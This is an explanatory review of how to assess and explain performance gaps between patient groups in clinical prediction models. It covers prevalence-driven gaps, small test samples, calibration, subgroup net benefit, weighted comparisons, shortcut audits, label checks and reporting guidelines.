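On the test data, the researchers compared their finished models with existing screening criteria and an established risk model, but not with their own models before mitigation. Their preferred model had an average gap of 0.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the US screening criteria. They call it unbiased because the gap was not significant in a t-test. The test treats 500 overlapping resamples of the same patients as independent observations, so its result depends on how many resamples the researchers draw. In the same test, their other model's gap of 0.8 points was significant, although the 95% interval ran from −5.9 to 7.2.

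### A depression study that explains its gap

*Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* explains how a prevalence difference leads to a performance gap. The researchers predicted depression in four datasets from the United States, France and the United Kingdom. In three, depression was more common among women, and the sensitivity of logistic regression was 41, 17 and 11 points higher for women. In the fourth, a dataset of French students, depression was about equally common in both sexes and sensitivity did not differ significantly.

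The researchers attribute the gap to this unequal class distribution, which they say leads the model to give men lower scores, so that a shared 50% cut-off misses more of the men with depression. Their mitigation technique, which sets separate cut-offs for disadvantaged groups, gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness in 18 of 32 comparisons, and reweighing did so in 12. Both methods can work by shifting one group's scores relative to its cut-off, so these results fit the researchers' explanation.

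The study doesn't establish whether the recorded prevalence is correct. The researchers note that questionnaires can produce wrong labels, but they don't address the problem because they consider it out of scope. In one of the US datasets, the researchers labelled participants as depressed if they scored at least 10 on a standard questionnaire, and they cite a specificity of 88% for it. At that specificity, about 12% of participants would reach the cut-off even if nobody were depressed. Only 8.7% did, so that specificity can't apply to this population. If men under-report their symptoms, a model could have equal measured sensitivity for both sexes and still miss a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women.

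### Why descriptions stop at counts

The best-documented reason is that other methods need clinical knowledge. Criscuolo and colleagues left out causal fairness measures because they require causal graphs, which software can't properly build without expert input. They also left out a metric that compares groups after allowing for a legitimate difference between them, because choosing that difference requires extensive knowledge of healthcare.

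A measure in the survey by Waller and colleagues shows where this judgement enters. It divides a difference in outcomes between groups A and B into a part that some other attribute explains and a part that it doesn't. For an attribute with values e, the explained part is

Σₑ [P(e | A) − P(e | B)] × [P(disease | e, A) + P(disease | e, B)] / 2

In the second invented clinic, 45% of group A and 5% of group B have a family history of the disease. In both groups, the disease rate is 21% among patients with a family history and 1% among those without. The formula gives 0.40 × 0.21 − 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.08, so family history accounts for the entire eight-point difference in prevalence. An expert still has to decide whether family history is an acceptable explanation. Waller and colleagues ask who that expert should be and warn that the decision may be mistaken or biased.

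Missing data are also a documented obstacle. Bleuze and colleagues found that only 43 of the 201 mental health papers reported any demographic information and only 17 specified that trained clinicians had provided the labels. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* lists poor data availability as a limit on fairness work, and none of its 12 studies published data from an institution. These figures show that papers often lack this information, but not that researchers would have examined label bias if they had had it.

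Convenience is a plausible reason why researchers describe their data with counts, but the evidence is circumstantial. Counts need no clinical judgement, and tools such as Amazon's compute them automatically. The mitigation techniques in *FAIR-CARE* likewise come ready-made from two software libraries. None of the reviews asked researchers why they described their data as they did. Researchers may also have little incentive to identify the cause of the gap, since a study can report success by its own criteria without doing so.

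Convenience can't be the whole explanation, because some measures other than counts, such as AUROC within each group and the proxy strength in the Data Bias Profile, are almost as easy to compute. Both still require knowing each patient's group.

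## What a fuller baseline assessment would require

Researchers can check most possible causes of a gap before trying to mitigate it. The steps below start with those that need only a model's predictions for a set of test patients, followed by those that need new data or clinical judgement.

| Step | What it can rule out | Possible with public data alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Count test patients by group and label | Conclusions based on a handful of patients | Yes |
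| Test the gap against chance | Sampling noise | Yes |
| Measure ranking, calibration and operating point in each group | A gap that comes only from where the cut-off falls | Yes |
| Compare groups after adjusting for prevalence, age and hospital | A gap that comes from differences in the mix of patients | If the dataset records them |
| Check a sample of labels against a better reference | Diagnoses missed more often in one group | Sometimes for images, rarely for tables |
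| Look for proxies and acquisition artefacts | Shortcuts through scanners, hospitals or missing values | If the dataset records them |
| Compare the dataset with the intended patients | Distortion from who entered the dataset | Rarely |
| Try the technique on data without the targeted bias | Gains that have nothing to do with that bias | Yes |

### Eight diseased patients

Many studies hold back about 20% of their patients for testing. In the invented clinic, this leaves 160 diseased patients in group A and only 8 in group B. The standard error of a sensitivity s measured on n diseased patients is √(s(1 − s)/n). At the 10% risk cut-off, this is about 18 percentage points for group B, whose sensitivity is 56%, and 3 points for group A, whose sensitivity is 84%. If the model finds 4 of the 8 patients in group B, the exact 95% confidence interval for the group's sensitivity runs from 16% to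 84%.

The true gap of 28 points is 1.6 standard errors, so a significance test at the 5% level would detect it roughly a third of the time. An observed gap would have to reach about 35 points to be significant. But the 13-point gap in false positive rates is nearly ten standard errors, because group B has 392 healthy test patients.

A reported gain is even less reliable. Each diseased patient in group B accounts for 12.5 points of sensitivity, so a technique that happens to detect two more narrows the gap by 25 points. Five-fold cross-validation, which tests every patient once, would use all 40 diseased patients and reduce the standard error to about 8 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 100 diseased patients. Finding that many would require 5,000 patients from group B, and the clinic has only 2,000.

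The simple formula isn't enough when a study compares several groups or has several images per patient. Resampling whole patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, handles both cases. A study should also state how large a gap it could have detected. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (*Lancet Digital Health*) and reported that fairness results rarely come with confidence intervals.

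### Ranking, calibration and operating point

If the gap is larger than chance would produce, measuring AUROC, calibration and the operating point within each group narrows down the causes. A prevalence difference produces similar AUROC and good calibration in both groups, but different operating points, when the model can identify the group. A lower AUROC in one group can't come from a shared cut-off. The model may have learned too little about that group, the disease may look different there, or, as in the second clinic, the mix of patients may make diseased and healthy patients harder to separate. These comparisons also need enough patients. With 8 diseased patients, the standard error of group B's AUROC is about 0.05.

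Studies omit calibration more often than any other measurement. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), another review, counted 184 uses of performance-based fairness metrics but only 9 assessments of calibration. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUROC between groups and including a calibration plot for each group alongside any summary of calibration. They advise against equalised odds as a single metric because it mixes two kinds of error, but consider gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate useful when reported together. They also advise against cross-group AUROC measures for now, citing unclear motivation and little clinical validation. The separation difference in the Data Bias Profile is partly based on such a measure.

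*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes a plot of predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome. A separate plot for each demographic group would show how many of its patients lie close to the cut-off, which largely determines how big a gap between groups a small shift in scores can cause.

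None of these measures shows whether using the model does a group any good. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose calculating net benefit within each group:

net benefit = prevalence × sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × w

Here w is the odds at the risk cut-off. At 10%, w is 1/9, which means the clinic would accept nine false alarms to find one case. The clinic's net benefit at this cut-off equals finding 68 cases per 1,000 patients in group A, and 7.7 in group B, with no false alarms. The maximum possible values are 100 and 20, so some of this difference is unavoidable. If the clinic equalised the error rates by flagging everyone who scores above 1, group B's net benefit would fall slightly below zero. If the recorded diagnoses are correct, group B would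 then be slightly worse off than if the model flagged none of them.

### Weighted comparisons

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to test whether some variable V explains a group's performance. V can be age, hospital, the label, the model's inputs or its score. The method has five steps:

1. Choose V.
2. Train a model that uses V to estimate the probability that each test patient belongs to group a.
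3. Use this probability, P(A = a | V), as the patient's weight and calculate performance over all test patients, whatever their group. The result, Mₐ, is the performance the whole population would have if V were distributed as it is in group a.
4. Subtract Mₐ from the group's actual, unweighted performance to get Tₐ.
5. Resample the test patients to get a confidence interval for Tₐ.

If m(R, Y) is the performance measure for a score R and label Y, then

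Tₐ = E[m(R, Y) | A = a] − Mₐ

In the second invented clinic, the disease depends on family history, and the model's sensitivity is 92.5% overall and 52.5% in group B. Of the 3,700 patients with a family history, 100 are in group B, so every patient with a family history gets a weight of 0.027. Of the 6,300 without one, 1,900 are in group B, so every patient without a family history gets a weight of 0.30. The weighted population has the equivalent of 21 diseased patients with a family history, whom the model flags, and 19 without, whom it misses. M_B is therefore 21/40, or 52.5%, and T_B is zero, which means family history fully explains why sensitivity is lower in group B.

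The next table gives T_B for sensitivity, in percentage points, in both clinics. "Inputs" means the patient data without the group.

| Adjusted for | What a value of zero supports | First clinic, score cut-off of 1, group not used | First clinic, 10% risk cut-off, group used | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients with the same data have the same risk in every group | +8 | −19 | 0 |
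| Label | Patients with the same label get similar scores in every group | 0 | −27 | −40 |
| Score | A given score means the same risk in every group | +8 | 0 | 0 |

Each column has a different pattern of zeros, although the patient counts are identical, so the results can be evidence against some causal graphs. Adjusting for the label removes the direct effect of prevalence on measures such as accuracy and positive predictive value. It leaves sensitivity unchanged, so T_B in the sensitivity row is group B's sensitivity minus the overall sensitivity.

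To adjust for age and hospital, researchers can estimate the weights from those two variables alone or from the two variables and the label. The weights are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1. Pfohl and colleagues prefer them to inverse weights, which can become extreme when a group has few patients of a certain kind.

A badly fitted model can pass these tests. Suppose the second clinic's model had learned its rule backwards and flagged only patients without a family history. Its sensitivity would be 5.5% in group A and 47.5% in group B, yet adjusting for family history would again give a T_B of zero. The test shows only that the model treats patients with the same data alike, so researchers also need to check that the model predicts well. Adjusting for the score has a similar weakness, because a model that leaves out useful information can still be calibrated.

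Adjusting for inputs is also uninformative when the inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to. Almost all the weight then falls on patients in group a, so the method compares the group with itself. A chest X-ray model would pass such a test for sex almost automatically, because the images reveal sex.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, where the causal graph is unknown, but not on clinical data. Differences in inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when predicting income than when predicting enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity as an input helped more with the insurance predictions, which fits the weighted results.

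### Checking a sample of labels

All the results so far depend on the recorded diagnoses used as labels. Matos and colleagues start their guide to choosing a fairness metric by asking whether the labels may encode unequal care. If so, they recommend metrics that don't use labels, such as the share of each group flagged. But those metrics can't show whether a model flags the right patients, so checking the labels is more informative where possible.

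The check can be fairly small. The clinic could re-examine 100 randomly chosen group B patients who have no diagnosis. If doctors missed 160 cases among the 1,960 undiagnosed patients, the clinic should find about eight of them, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 5,000. Even if it found none, the 95% upper limit would still allow 58 missed cases, more than the 40 on record, so the records could still be incomplete. The clinic should examine a similar sample from group A, since only a difference between the groups would create label bias.

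The sample must include patients whom the model did not flag. In the version of the clinic where doctors missed atypical cases, the balanced model flagged only 10% of those patients, so re-examining flagged patients would find few of them. The reference must also be free of the original fault, because repeating the usual test would miss the same patients.

### Shortcuts through scanners and missing values

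*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method for finding attributes that a model could use as shortcuts. An attribute can be anything the dataset records, including the hospital or the type of scanner. G-AUDIT measures two properties of each attribute.

Utility is how much information the attribute provides about the label. Its basic formula is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and A is now any attribute. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust for chance and for the number of categories. Detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the patient's data. To measure it, they train a model to predict the attribute, use cross-validation so that every patient contributes, and calculate the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

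When the disease causes the data, as in an X-ray, a model might infer the attribute just by recognising the disease. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate models for patients with and without the disease. They don't do this when the data cause the disease, because looking only at diseased patients can create a false association. For example, if trauma and infection are unrelated but both can kill, patients who died without trauma are more likely to have had an infection.

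They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and image dimensions scored highest on both measures, probably because they reflect the camera or clinic. The models could still predict the original height and width even though every image had been resized to the same size. A study that checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the strongest candidate shortcuts.

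Small utility values can still matter. In the invented clinic, knowing a patient's group removes only about 3% of the uncertainty about who has the disease, but this is enough to produce the 28-point sensitivity gap. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the skin images and linked it to malignancy about as strongly as the real attributes are. When they reversed the link in the test images, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and real links rarely reverse completely.

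A model can perform unequally across an attribute even when that attribute's utility is zero. If malignancy were equally common in light and dark skin but looked different on each, skin colour would have no utility, yet a model could still perform worse on dark skin. A high utility can reflect a legitimate predictor, since age is a real risk factor for skin cancer. Drenkow and colleagues say that separating reasonable inputs from flaws in the data requires domain expertise.

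An audit of records from 34,386 intensive-care patients found that many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A missing value may reflect the hospital's habits as well as how ill the patient was.

### Patients outside the dataset

A model can pass every check described so far and still fail for its intended patients if the dataset doesn't represent them. Whether this matters depends on how people were selected for the dataset. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model still predicts risk correctly if selection depended only on the model's inputs. If selection depended only on the disease, the predicted risks will be wrong, but a given score will still correspond to the same risk in every group. If it depended on both disease and group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups.

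For example, suppose half of group B's diseased patients never reach the clinic, while everyone else does. The odds of disease in the whole of group B are then twice what the records suggest, and a reported risk of 10% should be 18%. Calibration plots made from the clinic's records would look perfect. Detecting the problem would require information from outside the clinic, such as a disease registry or a survey of the population it serves.

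### Trying the technique where it should do nothing

A negative control is a test in which a treatment should have no effect. For a mitigation technique, it means applying the technique to data that lack the targeted bias but are otherwise similar. If the technique still produces a gain, the gain must come from something other than correcting that bias.

The invented clinic with correct diagnoses can be a negative control for label bias. Group-label balancing closes a 29-point sensitivity gap there, although there are no wrong labels to correct. If researchers found the same gain in a clinic where doctors had missed many cases, they couldn't attribute it to correcting the doctors' errors. Researchers can build such controls by simulation, as Stanley and colleagues did with brain images, or by altering a real dataset.

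A control can also reveal harm. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used non-clinical data to test methods that try to find and remove bias without being told which attribute causes it. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour can be made to correlate with the digit.

| Bias in the training data | Standard training | Four debiasing methods |
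|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2–84.1% |
| Weak and uncommon | 91.7% | 69.7–83.5% |
| Strong and widespread | 53.4% | 64.6–68.5% |

The methods helped only when bias was strong and widespread. They first train a model to learn the bias, then give less weight to the examples it finds easy. When few examples contain the bias, the first model learns the digits themselves, so the methods give too little weight to good training data. Kuang and colleagues fixed much of this by scrambling the images for the first model so that it couldn't learn the digits' shapes. On unbiased data, this raised the accuracy of the worst-performing method from 70.2% to 93.2%.

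Kuang and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are unrealistic. For each feature, they measure how far the mix of labels among examples with that feature diverges from the overall mix. They then count the examples that have a feature whose divergence exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, this includes every example in the usual benchmarks, compared with 8% in a large collection of everyday photographs and 15% in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. In the invented clinic, the divergence is about 0.06 for group B and lower for group A, so no patient would count, even though prevalence differs fivefold. Success on a severely biased benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will help with differences of the size found in clinics. However, clinical techniques, unlike these methods, usually use recorded groups, and they may cause less harm when there is no bias.

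### When adjustment hides unequal care

The most serious objection to this assessment is that prevalence, age and hospital can themselves reflect unequal care. If most of group B's patients attend a hospital with old scanners, comparing patients within hospitals may show no gap, even though group B still gets worse predictions. Matos and colleagues raise a related concern that all metrics comparing performance between groups use recorded outcomes as the standard, and so help preserve the status quo in healthcare.

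In the invented clinic, if the recorded prevalence of 2% is correct, lowering group B's cut-off from a 10% risk to a score of 1 reduces the group's net benefit from 7.7 cases per 1,000 patients to just below zero. If doctors missed 160 cases at random, the same change raises the true net benefit from 44 to 68 per 1,000. In the second case, researchers who treated the recorded prevalence as a legitimate explanation would keep a cut-off that harms group B.

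The objection is a good reason not to report adjusted results alone. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using both the unadjusted gap, which shows what happens to patients, and the adjusted gap, which helps to find the cause. If a gap disappears after adjusting for hospital, better scanners may help more than a change to the model. But the adjustment can't show whether it was fair for the groups to attend different hospitals.

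### Untestable assumptions, small groups and cost

Researchers cannot prove their causal assumptions from the clinic's records alone, but they can calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a decision. In the clinic, lowering group B's cut-off to a score of 1 becomes the better choice if doctors missed more than about 50 of the group's cases at random. Re-examining 120 undiagnosed patients and finding no disease would make that many missed cases unlikely. The calculation still assumes that doctors missed cases at random, but it gives critics a specific number to dispute.

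Small groups are harder to assess, especially those defined by several characteristics, such as older Black women. Pooling data from several hospitals adds patients but can introduce differences between hospitals. Sometimes there is still too little data to tell whether a gap exists. In that case, there is also too little to show that a technique closed one, so low power doesn't justify skipping the assessment and reporting a gain.

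Some steps take much more work than others. Counting patients, testing against chance, measuring performance within groups and calculating weighted comparisons all reuse the same predictions. G-AUDIT requires training extra models for each attribute. Checking labels takes clinicians' time and often requires access to patients, which may be why so few studies do it. But re-examining about a hundred patients per group is a small task compared with deploying a model across a hospital.

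### An audit limited to public data

In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) show what a study can and can't do with public data. They planned to check for unrepresentative data, proxies, data errors and changes over time. They couldn't check for changes over time in their main dataset, of US hospital patients with diabetes, because it doesn't record the year or hospital. They also didn't make their planned correction for proxies, because the final thresholds were unavailable.

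The study compared an ordinary random forest with a modified one for predicting readmission within 30 days. The modified version had extra inputs to indicate missing values and used weights to make the racial mix match a reference population. The test set had 20,203 hospital stays, of which 11.2% were followed by readmission.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between racial groups in the share flagged | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |
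| Lowest sensitivity in any racial group divided by the highest | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An describe a trade-off, although they could have claimed a large gain by reporting only the first row. They also report that the difference in shares flagged grew from 69 to 73 points in a second dataset of synthetic insurance claims. The first dataset's results look like the effect of a higher cut-off. In the invented clinic, raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% also narrows the absolute gap in sensitivity while making the ratio worse. The modified model may simply have flagged fewer patients, and testing this would require comparing the models at the same number of flags.

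A baseline needs its own check, as the Brier scores show. Giving every patient a risk of 11.2% would produce a Brier score of 0.099, less than half that of either model. Both models used class weighting, so the improvement from 0.231 to 0.213 started from a baseline that the weighting had made badly calibrated.

### What the guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. Its 27-item checklist sets minimum standards for reporting but does not prescribe which analyses to run. It covers fairness throughout and recommends reporting performance in important patient subgroups. According to the guideline, test data should represent the people on whom clinicians will use the model, and a plot is the best way to assess calibration. A study can follow these recommendations without identifying the cause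 of a performance gap between subgroups.

Researchers don't always follow the fairness recommendations. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a systematic review, checked nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports against TRIPOD+AI. One study fully reported its approach to fairness, and six didn't report it at all. TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for prediction models and is not usually applied to extracting facts from reports, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

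In their review of fairness metrics, Matos and colleagues write that three guidelines, TRIPOD+AI, FUTURE-AI and STANDING Together, treat fairness with "minimal specificity". Five of the review's nine authors also worked on TRIPOD+AI. Matos and colleagues attribute the vagueness to an incomplete understanding of fairness metrics. Of the 63 metrics they found, 33 depend on a cut-off that researchers may have chosen without a clinical reason, 19 were designed for healthcare, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical usefulness.

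They go further than the guidelines and recommend confidence intervals, analyses of overlapping groups such as older Black women, and metrics tied to patient outcomes. They also prefer setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group to pursuing equal performance whatever the trade-offs, because a gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may matter more or less to patients than a gap between 0.70 and 0.60. A minimum standard would also prevent a study from reporting success when a model performs equally badly for every group.
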